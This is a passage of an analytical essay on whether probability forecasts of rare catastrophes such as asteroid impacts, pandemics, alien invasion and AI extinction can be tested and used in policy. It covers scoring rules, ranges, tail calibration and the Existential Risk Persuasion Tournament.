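Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for asteroids. Small objects hit the atmosphere often and follow the same physics as large ones, so scientists can work out how often large ones should hit. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact it would take to darken the sky with dust and ruin harvests worldwide.

The extrapolation is short enough to do by hand. One of the fireball records that Cheng and Scolnic (2026) compare in *Asteroids Impacting the Solar System Planets and the Moon. II* implies 0.22 impacts a year by objects more than 10 metres wide, or one every four and a half years. In that record, the yearly rate for objects wider than D metres is

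0.22 × (D/10)^(−2.7)

An object 1 km wide is 100 times as wide as a 10-metre one, so it is about 250,000 times rarer. The table compares the results with the intervals in the *Planetary Exploration Horizon 2061 Report, Chapter 3* (2022), which draw on models of the whole asteroid population.

| Width | Extrapolated from fireballs | From population models |
|---|---|---|
| 140 m | every 5,700 years | every few tens of thousands of years |
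| 1 km | every 1.1 million years | every million years |
| 10 km | every 570 million years | every few hundred million years |

A long extrapolation isn't reliable on its own. *Power-law size distributions in geoscience revisited* (2018) found that the energies of 748 fireballs follow a power law over a roughly thousandfold range, but a 10 km asteroid has a billion times the energy of a 10-metre one. titotal distrusted the extrapolation from terrorist attacks for the same reason. Asteroid forecasts are better because astronomers can count large asteroids without waiting for one to hit.

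In *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (2025), Nugent, Andersen and colleagues simulated the orbits of five million asteroids over 150 years, and three hit the Earth. That is a 4 in a billion chance per asteroid per year. Telescope surveys suggest about 22,800 real asteroids are wider than 140 metres, which gives one impact every 11,000 years. One more simulated hit would have made that 8,000 years, and one fewer 17,000. The researchers think undiscovered asteroids probably move much like the known ones, though objects from other star systems might be an exception.

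Even so, Cheng and Scolnic found that fireball records imply 2 to 21 times as many 10-metre impacts as population models do. Comets could explain some of the gap. Given this difference at 10 metres, the close match at 1 km in the table may be partly luck. An estimate can therefore meet the essay's standard and still need a wide range, but astronomers know what to measure to narrow it.

Governments already use asteroid probabilities. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) notifies them when an object wider than about 10 metres has more than a 1% chance of hitting the Earth. According to IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025), the chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit in 2032 was 1.2% on 27 January 2025, 3.1% on 18 February and 0.004% on 23 February. These figures were based on measurements of the asteroid's position, not a forecaster's instincts, and three separate centres calculated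 the last one. The 3.1% was a reasonable forecast at the time.

### Pandemics and aliens on the same scale

Natural pandemics are fairly similar to asteroids because there are real cases to count, though the record is much shorter and medicine and travel keep changing the risk. *Pandemic risk* starts from six influenza pandemics since the 1700s that each killed 0.03% to 0.08% of the world's population, and cites a modelling exercise that put the chance of another on the scale of 1918 at 0.5% to 1% a year. Samotsvety's 22% also belongs in this category.

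Estimates of the risk from engineered pandemics have much weaker support. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* begins with a consultancy's estimate that laboratory accidents in the United States have a 0.002% to 0.1% chance per year of causing a global pandemic. It doubles this to include deliberate misuse, then multiplies by four on the assumption that a quarter of such research happens in the United States. The result is a yearly chance of 0.016% to 0.8%, a fiftyfold range that doesn't include any uncertainty about the multipliers.

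Forecasts that a pandemic will end humanity have no past cases to draw on. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?* cites an informal survey at a 2008 conference, in which the median estimates of the chance of human extinction by 2100 were 0.05% from a natural pandemic and 2% from an engineered one. By the essay's standard, these figures are no better than the AI forecasts.

There is even less evidence for estimating the chance of alien invasion. Caballero's *Estimating the prevalence of malicious extraterrestrial civilizations* (2022) uses human history as its set of past cases. It counts 51 countries that had invaded another since 1915, weights them by military spending, and assumes that invasions become rarer as energy use grows. This gives a 0.0014% chance that an advanced civilisation would invade another. Using this figure and estimates of 15,785 civilisations and 40 billion habitable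 planets in the galaxy, Caballero concluded that a planet we send a message to has about a 1 in 1.8 billion chance of hosting a hostile civilisation.

His own inputs imply 0.22 hostile civilisations among 40 billion planets, or 1 in 180 billion. He seems to have multiplied two percentages without converting them, which made his result 100 times too high. He then compared that result, a chance per message, with the chance per year of a planet-killing asteroid. The arithmetic is easy to correct, but no evidence shows that aliens would behave like the countries on his list.

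There is a little theory about the risk of an alien attack. Korhonen (2013), in *MAD with aliens?*, suggests that few people have analysed this risk because they assume nobody can analyse how aliens make decisions. He applies the logic of nuclear deterrence and argues that a paranoid civilisation would have to worry that a friendly message was a trap for aggressors. His argument is sensible if aliens think like human strategists. But Samotsvety's estimate of 0.00014% still has no past cases, solid theory or relevant track record to support it.

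### Justifying the rules to the people who bear them

The essay's argument about legitimacy would matter even if forecasts were somewhat better. Unlike people who publish odds for the Kentucky Derby, a government that acts on a probability owes the public an explanation, and it can only get that explanation from the forecaster. Narayanan and Kapoor appeal to a principle of liberal democracy, that the state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This matters most when a rule imposes a heavy burden that falls much more on some people than others. Their example is a ban on releasing AI models for anyone to download and modify, which would make many people and companies give up something valuable because of a speculative risk.

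The same principle is easier to satisfy for pandemics. A government that closes restaurants during an outbreak can justify the decision to the owners by showing them how many people are dying and what happened in earlier outbreaks. A hunch shared by three forecasters would not be enough to justify it.

But governments also make costly decisions about dangers with almost no past cases, such as nuclear war. James Acton, a nuclear policy expert, has compared forecasting it to predicting a modern US election using only results from before the voting rules changed in 1804. Yet few people conclude that governments should ignore nuclear war. The principle also protects people from restrictions more than from risks that others impose on them. If a laboratory wants to do research that could start a pandemic, its neighbours could reasonably ask it for a justification too. The essay puts the burden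 of proof on whoever wants to restrict freedom, which is a moral choice and doesn't follow from the weakness of the forecasts.

The essay also gives reasons to think AI forecasts are too high. For instance, people who believe AI is extremely powerful are more likely to work on it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The essay adds that a forecaster with a range in mind should report the higher end, because logarithmic scores punish underestimates heavily. This last point is overstated, because reporting the mean of the range gives the best expected score, as the essay acknowledges in a footnote.

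### Policies that work either way

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that work across a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, they recommend "no regret" measures such as early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, and more technical expertise in government. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the same institute in 2026, they accept that precautionary limits are sometimes right but say they need a stronger justification, especially when less restrictive measures could deal with the risk. To guard against biological weapons, they want companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA, which helps whether or not the attacker uses AI.

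This is good advice wherever such policies exist, as with the $100 million pandemic programme, which was worth buying at every forecast.

Requiring a policy to help even if the risk is negligible is much stricter, because it rules out pure insurance. A vaccine stockpile or a spacecraft kept ready to deflect an asteroid is a waste of money if the disaster never comes. A government that followed this rule would be badly prepared for rare disasters. Governments need some idea of how likely a disaster is to decide how much money to risk wasting on protection against it.

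The approach also fails when a policy that reduces one risk could increase another. *AI as Normal Technology* admits that making powerful AI widely available would strengthen defences against ordinary misuse but could make a superintelligent system harder to control. It recommends pursuing such policies cautiously and staying ready to change course. That may be wise, but it depends on a judgement that superintelligence is unlikely or distant.

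### Belief, Plausibility and ignorance

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology looks for a way to express uncertainty without probability. "P(doom)" is a common nickname for the chance of an AI apocalypse. Lohn uses evidence theory, a mathematical framework developed in the twentieth century.

Suppose you have seen three sides of a six-sided die. One has a star, and the other two are blank. Belief is the strength of the evidence for an outcome. Only one side definitely has a star, so your Belief in rolling a star is 1/6. Plausibility is one minus the strength of the evidence against the outcome. Two sides are definitely blank, so the Plausibility of rolling a star is 4/6. If you had to give a single probability, you might say 1/3, because one of the three sides you have seen has a star.

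A confidence triplet divides 100% among certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. Two experts who both put a catastrophe at 25% might have very different triplets. One might be 25% certain that it will happen and 75% certain that it won't. The other might be 0.1% certain that it will, 0.3% certain that it won't, and 99.6% ignorant. To get the probability, Lohn's method divides the certainty that it will happen by the sum of the two certainties, so both experts get 25%.

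He also gives rules for combining sources. Suppose Mrs Peacock, a witness who is 80% reliable, accuses Colonel Mustard of a murder, and Miss Scarlett, who is 75% reliable, accuses Professor Plum. Multiplying the two figures gives a 60% chance that both are reliable, but they can't both be, because they contradict each other.

- Dempster's rule throws out the impossible case and scales up the rest. Mustard's guilt then has a Belief of 50% and a Plausibility of 62.5%.
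- Yager's rule counts the impossible case as ignorance, which gives 20% and 85%.
- Logarithmic pooling is for experts who have read the same evidence, and works like a geometric mean. If two such experts are 4.5% and 6% certain of a catastrophe and both are 70% ignorant, the combined certainty is 5.2%.

These tools require slightly less of an expert, who can leave part of the 100% unassigned, but they mostly present the same evidence in a different form. Someone who can't justify a 25% chance of catastrophe can't justify 0.1% certainty either, and the rules for combining experts' judgments require extra assumptions about how reliable and independent the experts are. Lohn acknowledges that Belief and Plausibility, like probabilities, are "attempts to quantify the unknowable".

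The extra assumptions matter a great deal. Lohn combines two independent experts who are 15% and 20% confident in a catastrophe. If the rest of each expert's 100% represents ignorance, the combined Belief is 32%. If it represents confidence that no catastrophe will come, Dempster's rule gives 4.2%. Bayes' rule also gives 4.2% if both experts started at 50% and independent evidence lowered their estimates. But if they started at 1% and independent evidence raised their estimates to 15% and 20%, the combined probability is 81%.

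The brief's most useful advice is to also ask experts how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one. The answers would distinguish the pandemic forecast from the alien one more clearly than two percentages do. However, Lohn expects that experts who admit their ignorance could produce alarmingly high Plausibility figures and prompt more aggressive policies, the opposite of what Narayanan and Kapoor want.

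### "Negligible" is an estimate too

Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, replied to the 2024 essay within a month in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024). Hickman points out that people who reject probabilities still make forecasts in words. For example, the original essay refers to policies that help if the risk is "negligible", and says that restricting AI would probably increase the risk of extinction. Hickman asks how large that increase would be, and what range of estimates the recommended policies are supposed to cover.

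Aryeh Englander, an early reader of the essay, made a similar point in a comment on AI Snake Oil, the newsletter that published it. He argued that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would make it worse. He also thought that policies should help whether the risk turns out to be high or negligible.

In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Alexander argues that a situation isn't safe just because it is completely uncertain. If astronomers saw an alien starship 100 miles long approaching the Earth, people would worry even though they had no base rate for what happens next. *Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well* argues that the effect of doubt depends on the default outcome. Doubt about a gloomy prediction is reassuring if things will go well unless something unusual happens, but worrying if they will go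 badly unless people get something difficult right. With no starship in sight, the default is that no invasion happens, so ignorance about aliens is a poor reason to fear one this decade.

These replies show that ignorance doesn't justify a low number, but they don't show that anyone has a good one. Alexander himself describes how easily people can choose past cases to suit their conclusions. About a hundred major inventions have not killed humanity, which suggests a risk from AI near 0%, while in about a dozen cases a more intelligent human species replaced its predecessor, which suggests a risk near 100%. He then gives his own estimate of 33%, and Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly ask where that number came from.

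Hickman has a better argument, that probabilities help people find out why they disagree and notice when their views should change. She imagines a sceptic who puts extinction by AI at one in a million and a worrier who puts it at 10%. Then an AI-assisted cyberattack shuts down the US power grid for a day. The sceptic, who had given such an attack a 1% chance, raises the estimate of extinction to one in a thousand. The worrier, who had given it an 80% chance, raises the estimate only to 10.2%.

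The sceptic's numbers are inconsistent. Someone who sees a 1% chance of an event that would raise their estimate to 1 in 1,000 should already estimate at least 1 in 100,000, because 1% of 1/1,000 is 1/100,000. The error supports Hickman's case, since nobody could have caught it if the sceptic had said "very unlikely" before the attack and "unlikely" after it. It also shows how easily a careful person can give a tiny probability that conflicts with their other beliefs.

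### What also counts against a range

Most of Narayanan and Kapoor's objections also apply to ranges. A range for alien invasion has no more past cases or theory behind it than a single number, and a track record is even harder to establish for ranges. If forecasters tend to overestimate a risk, the top of the range will be too high, and a government that prepares for the worst case will rely on that figure.

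Their alternative, choosing policies that work across all reasonable estimates, also needs a range, because someone has to decide which estimates are reasonable. If every number from 0% to 100% counts, hardly any policy with a serious cost will qualify.

The objection about false authority, by contrast, counts mainly against point estimates. Ministers could mistake 0.00014% for a measurement, but few would make that mistake with "0.00000025% to 0.1%". The argument from legitimacy can even favour a range. If a rule that closes restaurants is worthwhile at the lowest pandemic forecast, 10%, the owners can't defeat it by arguing that 22% is too high. They can still challenge the forecasters' evidence, and the government can point to four pandemics in a hundred years.

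## How many forecasts it takes to tell good from bad

Narayanan and Kapoor think a government can't use forecasters' track records to decide whose forecasts of rare disasters to trust. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* gives a thought experiment to show why.

Suppose two forecasters, F and G, each answer a long series of yes-or-no questions. The true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and both forecasters know them all. F always states the true probability. G does too, except that G says 1% whenever the true probability is lower than that. If an event has a 1 in a million chance, F says 1 in a million and G says 1%.

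Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that each forecaster would have to make about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score, or about a trillion under the Brier score, before F, the better forecaster, had a 95% chance of having the better score. They conclude that nobody could ever detect a forecaster who systematically overestimates tail risks.

### Giving both forecasters the same questions

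These huge numbers come from one detail of the set-up, which is that F and G forecast different sets of events. F might happen to get questions with more surprises than G's, or fewer. A perfect forecaster's logarithmic score on such questions averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.5 from one question to the next, while G's refusal to go below 1% worsens the average by only 0.000025. It takes an enormous number of questions for luck to average out to less than that. (The essay gives only orders of magnitude. Filling in the constants makes the figures about 2 billion and 2 trillion.)

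If a tournament gives everyone the same questions, F and G get identical scores on every question with a true probability above 1%, so luck on those questions doesn't affect the comparison. Only the remaining 1% of questions can make their scores differ.

The calculation that follows is new and does not come from the essay. Let ε be the lowest probability that G will state, here 0.01. On a question with a true probability p below ε, F's expected lead in the logarithmic score is

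p ln(p/ε) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − ε))

Averaged over all p from 0 to ε, this comes to about ε/4. The variance of the lead is also about ε/4. After n such questions, F's expected total lead is nε/4, with a standard deviation of √(nε/4). F has a 95% chance of being ahead when the expected lead is 1.645 standard deviations, which gives

n = 1.645² × 4/ε ≈ 10.8/ε

or about 1,100 questions. Under the Brier score the average lead is ε²/3 and the variance is ε³/3, so n is about 8.1/ε, or 800 questions.

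| Questions | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions for F and G (the essay's estimate) | about 100 million | about 1 trillion |
| The same questions, with true probabilities from 0 to 1 | 108,000 | 81,000 |
| The same questions, all with true probabilities under 1% | 1,100 | 800 |

The useful questions are the ones on which F and G disagree, so organisers can find them without knowing the true probabilities. Counting how many of the events happen works about as well as scoring the forecasts. If G's 1% were right for all 1,100 questions, about 11 of the events would happen. The average true probability is 0.5%, so we should expect five or six. If G were right, the chance of five or fewer would be only 3.8%.

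The calculation assumes a normal distribution, which is a rough fit when the result depends on about five events. Treating the events as a Poisson process, the usual model for rare independent events, gives F a 93% chance of being ahead after 1,100 questions, and it takes about 1,400 to reach 95%. F gains about 0.005 points on G for each question on which nothing happens, but loses 4.6 points to G if an event that F put at 1 in 10,000 does happen. That loss cancels the gains from about 920 questions without an event.

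The organisers also need more questions if the outcomes are correlated. A war can settle dozens of questions at once, such as those about oil prices, refugees and elections. If the questions come in groups of 20, and outcomes within a group have a correlation of 0.1, the organisers need about three times as many questions as they would if the questions were independent.

Still, asking a few thousand short-term questions is feasible, so "undetectable" is too strong for a forecaster who never goes below 1%. Detecting one who never goes below 1 in 10,000 would take about 108,000 questions on events rarer than that, and detecting one who never goes below 1 in a million would take 10.8 million.

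Small samples are also a problem for ordinary forecasts. *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World*, by an employee of Metaculus, simulated a perfect forecaster and several noisy ones who all answered the same questions. One noisy forecaster, off by 6.5 percentage points on average, still beat the perfect one in about 24% of 50-question tournaments. With 100 questions, a standard statistical test detected even a fairly large difference in skill less than half the time.

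Suppose the true chance of a natural pandemic in a decade is 22%, which is Samotsvety's aggregate forecast, and a rival forecasts 10%. The 22% forecaster would need about 105 decades, or 105 other independent questions with the same probabilities, to have a 95% chance of a better total logarithmic score.

### When nothing happens

The most common evidence about a rare event is that it hasn't happened. If each of n independent events has probability p, the chance that none happens is (1 − p)^n, which drops to 5% when n is about 3/p. So if a forecaster gave 300 independent events a 1% chance each and none happened, the forecasts were probably too high.

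| Stated probability | Quiet questions needed to reject it |
|---|---|
| 22% (natural pandemic, aggregate) | 13 |
| 1% | 300 |
| 0.1% (highest alien forecast) | 3,000 |
| 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 0.00014% (alien invasion, aggregate) | 2.1 million |
| 0.00000025% (lowest alien forecast) | 1.2 billion |

None of the 500 decades of recorded history included an alien invasion. If those decades are comparable to this one, that record rules out any forecast above about 0.6% per decade. This limit is six times the highest forecast that Samotsvety published, so the record can't rule out any of the three forecasters' numbers. Testing the aggregate forecast of 0.00014% in the same way would take 21 million years, unless simulated decades could substitute for real ones.

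A long run of questions without a catastrophe can show that a forecast was too high, but not by how much. If no catastrophe happens in 30,000 questions, a forecast of 1 in 10,000 for each looks too high, but 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion both fit the record.

Forecasts that are too low can prove wrong much faster. Suppose a forecaster gives 100 separate events a 1 in 10,000 chance each, and one of them happens. If the forecasts were right, the chance of that was only about 1%, so a single event is enough to cast doubt on the forecaster.

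All of this depends on finding comparable questions. A forecaster could collect 30,000 forecasts of 1 in 10,000 from lotteries, burst dams and power cuts, and pass every test on them, without anyone learning whether the forecaster understands pandemics. The questions should also matter about equally. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, defines forecasts as calibrated on a set of events when the probabilities add up to the number of events that happen:

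p₁ + p₂ + … + p_d = y₁ + y₂ + … + y_d

where each y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Höltgen proves that if this holds within every group of equally valued outcomes, a person's expected total gain or loss equals the actual total. An insurer with thousands of similar policies can come close to this. A health minister who has 1,000 forecasts about minor outbreaks and one about a pandemic can't, because nearly all the possible deaths depend on the one forecast that has no group.

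### What an error costs

Under the logarithmic score, a forecast of zero receives an infinite penalty if the event happens. Narayanan and Kapoor describe this as one of the score's main benefits and the reason Metaculus uses it. Overstating a small probability adds little to the penalty on any one question, as long as the stated figure is still low. The table shows the penalties when an event's true probability is 1 in 10,000.

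| Stated probability | Penalty if nothing happens | Penalty if the event happens | Average cost of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | infinite | infinite |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.00001 | 11.5 | 0.00014 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0001 | 9.2 | 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.001 | 6.9 | 0.00067 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.01 | 4.6 | 0.0095 |

Narayanan and Kapoor infer from the infinite penalty for a forecast of zero that forecasters have a reason to guess too high. But for forecasts above zero, the average penalty for overstating this risk tenfold is nearly five times the penalty for understating it tenfold. Someone who overstates the risk loses a tiny amount on almost every question, while someone who understates it loses almost nothing until the event happens, then loses heavily. In a tournament with 100 such questions, the event will probably never happen, and the forecaster with the lowest numbers will win by a negligible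 margin.

Forecasters therefore have a reason to lower their probabilities if they want to win a short tournament, or to raise them if they fear a humiliating miss.

### A range that is never wrong

Suppose a forecaster answers 100 questions with "between 10% and 30%". A simple test is to add up the lower ends and the upper ends, and check whether the number of events that happened falls between the two totals, 10 and 30. The weakness of this test is that a forecaster who always answers "between 0% and 100%" always passes.

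A good score would therefore have to reward narrow ranges without pushing people to claim more precision than they have. The Brier score is strictly proper for single numbers, meaning that only an honest forecast gets the best expected score. *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities* (Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, 2011; fuller version 2012) showed that no real-valued score is strictly proper for lower and upper probabilities, so none can meet this requirement for ranges.

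Suppose a tournament scores single numbers with the Brier score and wants to score the range "10% to 30%" as well. It could score whichever end turns out closer to the truth, which gives a penalty of 0.01 if the event doesn't happen (using the 10%) and 0.49 if it does (using the 30%). But then "0% to 100%" would always get a perfect score of zero, so the organisers would have to add a penalty for wide ranges.

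If the charge is 0.0576, the range gets a penalty of 0.0676 without the event and 0.5476 with it, the same as the Brier scores for saying 26%. With a higher charge, 26% scores better than the range whether or not the event happens, so nobody should state the range. With a lower charge, the range always scores better, so even a person who firmly believes 26% should state the range. At exactly 0.0576, the two answers always score the same, so neither a person with the range nor a person with the single number has a reason to prefer their own answer.

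Changing the scoring formula doesn't solve this. Any formula gives the range one penalty if the event happens and another if it doesn't, and some single number will have penalties that are both lower than the range's, both higher or both equal to them.

Joyce thinks that beliefs should be no more precise than the evidence and that accuracy is what makes beliefs rational. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler use the theorem to argue that he can't hold both views. A defender of ranges could reply that accuracy isn't the only thing that makes beliefs rational, but that would leave ranges without the test that single numbers have.

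### Bringing in the decision-maker

Work since 2024 avoids the theorem by changing what the score can depend on. Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, first prove the negative result again. In their version, any score under which honesty is never a disadvantage must give every forecast the same score. They trace the problem to forecasters who can't rank two answers because one is better under some of their probabilities and worse under others.

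Their solution is for the decision-maker to say how they will turn a range into a decision, for example by averaging over it or looking only at the worst case. The forecaster then receives a share of what the decision-maker gains. This is not enough to ensure an honest range if the forecaster knows the exact method in advance. A minister who always uses the midpoint will treat "10% to 30%" and "15% to 25%" alike, so the forecaster has no reason to be honest about the ends.

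Singh and colleagues therefore have the decision-maker choose the method at random after hearing the range, and tell the forecaster only how likely each method is. Suppose the minister will use the lower end plus a randomly drawn fraction of the width. A forecaster whose real range is 10% to 30% expects the best score by stating that range, since it's the only one that gives the right number for every fraction. Stating "15% to 25%" would worsen the expected Brier score by 0.0008.

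This is an advance because it gives someone with a range a strict incentive to state it. But it is demanding, because the forecaster has to adopt the minister's random weights when deciding what to say. A forecaster who thinks the evidence can't justify any weights may refuse.

The method also does little for very small probabilities. The alien range runs from 1 in 400 million to 1 in 1,000, and a point partway along it depends almost entirely on the upper end, so raising the lower end to 1 in a million would hardly change any score. The method also encourages honest reports without adding knowledge, and drawing at random doesn't reduce the number of decades without an invasion needed to test the upper end.

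In *Scoring Rules and Calibration for Imprecise Probabilities*, Fröhlich and Williamson (2024) also tie the score to a decision. A range's score is the loss to a decision-maker who acts on it using the worst-case rule. They then judge the range by its worst average loss over a set of probabilities that might have produced the data. Such a set could describe, for example, tosses of a coin whose bias keeps changing.

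With single probabilities, good scores and good calibration go together, but Fröhlich and Williamson found that the range with the best score need not be calibrated. For example, a minister who follows the worst-case rule buys the $100 million programme against alien invasion whenever the upper end of the range is above 1 in 100,000. The minister will buy it after hearing either "0.00000025% to 0.1%" or "0% to 100%", so the two ranges get the same score. Anyone who reports that a range scored well should therefore say for which decision.

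You can also find out a person's range without scoring the range itself. In *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues (2025) use an ordinary proper score for single numbers and ask which single forecasts the person would find acceptable. Which forecasts they accept depends on how they make decisions.

- Under E-admissibility (best under at least one probability), the acceptable forecasts are exactly the person's set. Someone torn between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a billion would accept those two numbers and nothing in between.
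- Under maximality (no single alternative is better under every probability), the person would also accept everything between the two.
- Under the worst-case rule, the person accepts only one number. With the Brier score it is 50% if the range includes 50%, and otherwise the end of the range nearest to 50%.

A person who follows the worst-case rule and believes "10% to 30%" would therefore say 30%, and one with the alien range would say 0.1%. Readers who saw only these single numbers would think the person was confident and pessimistic. Schervish and colleagues also show that the 50% becomes 57.7% under another strictly proper score, while the answers under the other two rules stay the same.

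### Intervals for things that can be measured

None of these difficulties affects an interval for a quantity, such as a death toll or a death rate. The death rate of a new flu will eventually be known, at least roughly, and it will fall inside the interval or outside it. The probability of an alien invasion can't be checked this way, because people can only observe whether an invasion happens.

The usual score for a 95% interval is its width plus a penalty of 40 times the distance by which the true value misses it. The multiplier is 2 divided by the 5% that the interval leaves out. Lower scores are better. For example, one preprint put the death rate of H5N1 between 0.5% and 64.2%, and an imaginary rival says 10% to 20%.

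| True death rate | Score for 0.5% to 64.2% | Score for 10% to 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 63.7 | 10 |
| 30% | 63.7 | 410 |

Someone who expects the truth to fall outside 10% to 20% more than occasionally will do better with the wide interval. The best expected score comes from placing the ends so that the true value has a 2.5% chance of lying below the interval and the same chance of lying above it. This works because statisticians can score each end separately as a quantile, a value that the outcome has a stated chance of falling below.

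The advice to "give a range" can mean a range of outcomes or a range of probabilities. If a forecaster says "this flu would kill 1 to 20 million people," the outcome can test the claim. "The chance of this flu spreading is 10% to 30%" can be tested only through a decision or a long series of similar forecasts.

### Testing the far end of a curve

Taleb's side of the earlier argument wanted forecasts of a whole curve of losses, and Tetlock's side agreed that the logarithmic score could judge them. *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* (Brehmer and Strokorb, 2019) shows that no proper score can reliably separate forecasters who get the tail of the curve right from those who get it wrong, even when they state the whole curve. Scoring a single measure of the tail is also difficult. Expected shortfall, which insurers use to measure the average loss beyond a threshold, can be scored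 only together with the quantile where it starts. No scoring function can test a stated tail index, even in combination with other ordinary measures.

They mix a correct forecast with a small share of a curve that has a much fatter tail. As that share shrinks, the mixture's expected score approaches the correct forecast's. But however small the share, the fatter-tailed curve dominates at large enough losses, so the mixture has that curve's tail index.

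Suppose that, among pandemics that kill more than a million people, 99% have death tolls drawn from a curve with a tail index of 1.5 and 1% from a curve with an index of 0.5. A forecaster who uses 1.5 for all of them will be almost right about ordinary pandemics. But the true chance of passing 100 million deaths is twice the forecast, and the true chance of passing a billion is 11 times the forecast. If no pandemic can kill more than 8 billion people, the true average toll is 4.7 million and the forecaster's is 3 million.

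Using the logarithmic score to show that this forecaster is wrong would take on the order of 10,000 pandemics that each killed more than a million people, by the same kind of calculation as for F and G. Cirillo and Taleb's list has 18 such pandemics.

Strictly, the theorem applies only to losses without limit, and a tiny share of a fat tail matters less to a planner when the world's population caps the toll. A share of 0.1% would raise the average toll in this example by only about 6%. But the problem with samples remains even when losses are capped. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), which applies proper scores to AI models that predict from tables of data, gives the same warning and adds that checking forecasts of rare events can take large samples even with suitable scores.

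Weather forecasters have enough data to test the tail itself. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues, 2025) splits the test into the two parts that Taleb wanted to keep separate. The first part checks whether outcomes pass a threshold as often as the forecasts imply. The second checks the sizes of only the outcomes that passed the threshold, by finding each one's percentile in the part of the forecast curve above it. If the forecasts of severity are right, these percentiles will be evenly spread, with as many between 0 and 10 as between 90 and 100.

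A forecaster can be well calibrated overall and still fail this test. Wessel and colleagues tried three kinds of model on wind speeds in the United Kingdom, from simple formulas to flexible neural networks, and none gave calibrated forecasts of extreme winds. Penalising errors on extreme winds during training helped, but it made the forecasts of ordinary winds less reliable.

*Post-Hoc Tail Calibration of Probabilistic Predictions Above an Operational Threshold* (Shahroudi and Kull, 2026) presents a way to correct a finished model's forecasts when retraining isn't possible. The threshold is chosen in advance, such as the wind speed at which a bridge has to close. The method uses past forecasts and outcomes to adjust the probability of passing the threshold, and separately adjusts the shape of the probability curve above it. Across eight standard datasets, this gave better calibration at the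 threshold than leaving the forecasts alone or correcting the whole curve at once, though overall scores were sometimes worse.

Shahroudi and Kull also illustrate how an ordinary check can miss the problem. In their diagram of 1,000 forecasts, the percentiles of all the outcomes look evenly spread because the opposite errors of different forecasts cancel out, but the percentiles of the 150 outcomes above the threshold do not. With 20 outcomes above the threshold, they note, sorting the percentiles into ten groups would leave about two in each, too few to show whether the spread is even. The 18 epidemics known to have killed more than a million people would leave fewer than two in each group on average.

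## What tournaments on existential risk found

Building a track record on rare disasters takes thousands of questions, and no track record exists for human extinction. In 2022 Philip Tetlock and his colleagues tried a quicker method. They asked 169 people to forecast extinction and other global disasters up to 2100, and to answer dozens of smaller questions that would be resolved within a few years. The participants could debate the forecasts for four months.

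The Forecasting Research Institute, run by Tetlock, the economist Ezra Karger and Josh Rosenberg, held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger said that one reason for the tournament was *The Precipice*, by the philosopher Toby Ord. Many people quoted the book's table of risks, but the estimates were Ord's own, and Karger and Tetlock could find no large survey to compare them with.

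The participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and disease. The experts were volunteers, and 42% of them had attended a meetup of effective altruists, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Worry about extinction is common in that movement. Bridget Williams, who wrote up the pandemic results with the institute, warns that the 14 "biorisk experts", eight of them graduate students, do not represent their field. Three superforecasters told Karger that they wouldn't take part because they thought the risks were not real.

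The organisers spent about six months on definitions. They defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of humanity, or about 800 million people, within five years. That is 800 times the threshold in Samotsvety's table. They defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people surviving.

Participants first forecast alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their forecasts. Next, the organisers merged the teams so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other. Finally, each team read the other teams' forecasts.

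### Paying for forecasts about 2100

The organisers paid participants for persuasion based on teammates' votes for the most helpful comments and explanations. For accuracy on the short-run questions, they set aside money for bonuses in 2024 and 2030, calculated with a proper scoring rule. Neither method works for 2100, since few people will work harder today for a bonus 78 years away. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock had already argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly.

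For the distant questions, the organisers asked each person for their own forecast and for guesses at what the superforecasters and the experts would each say. They rewarded guesses that came close but did not reward people's own forecasts.

Rewarding people for predicting another group's forecasts can encourage honest thinking if that group is careful and well informed, because the best guess at its forecasts is wherever the evidence seems to point. Karger and his colleagues tested the idea on 1,500 members of the public, using questions that would soon have answers. One group of 500 got no reward for accuracy, another earned money for being close to the truth, and the last earned money for being close to the forecasts of a set of superforecasters. The two paid groups did about equally well, and both beat the unpaid one.

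Extinction is a harder case. A participant with a strong argument that nobody else has heard will lose money by acting on it, because the others' forecasts won't reflect it. If the whole target group is wrong by a factor of ten, the best-paid participant will be too.

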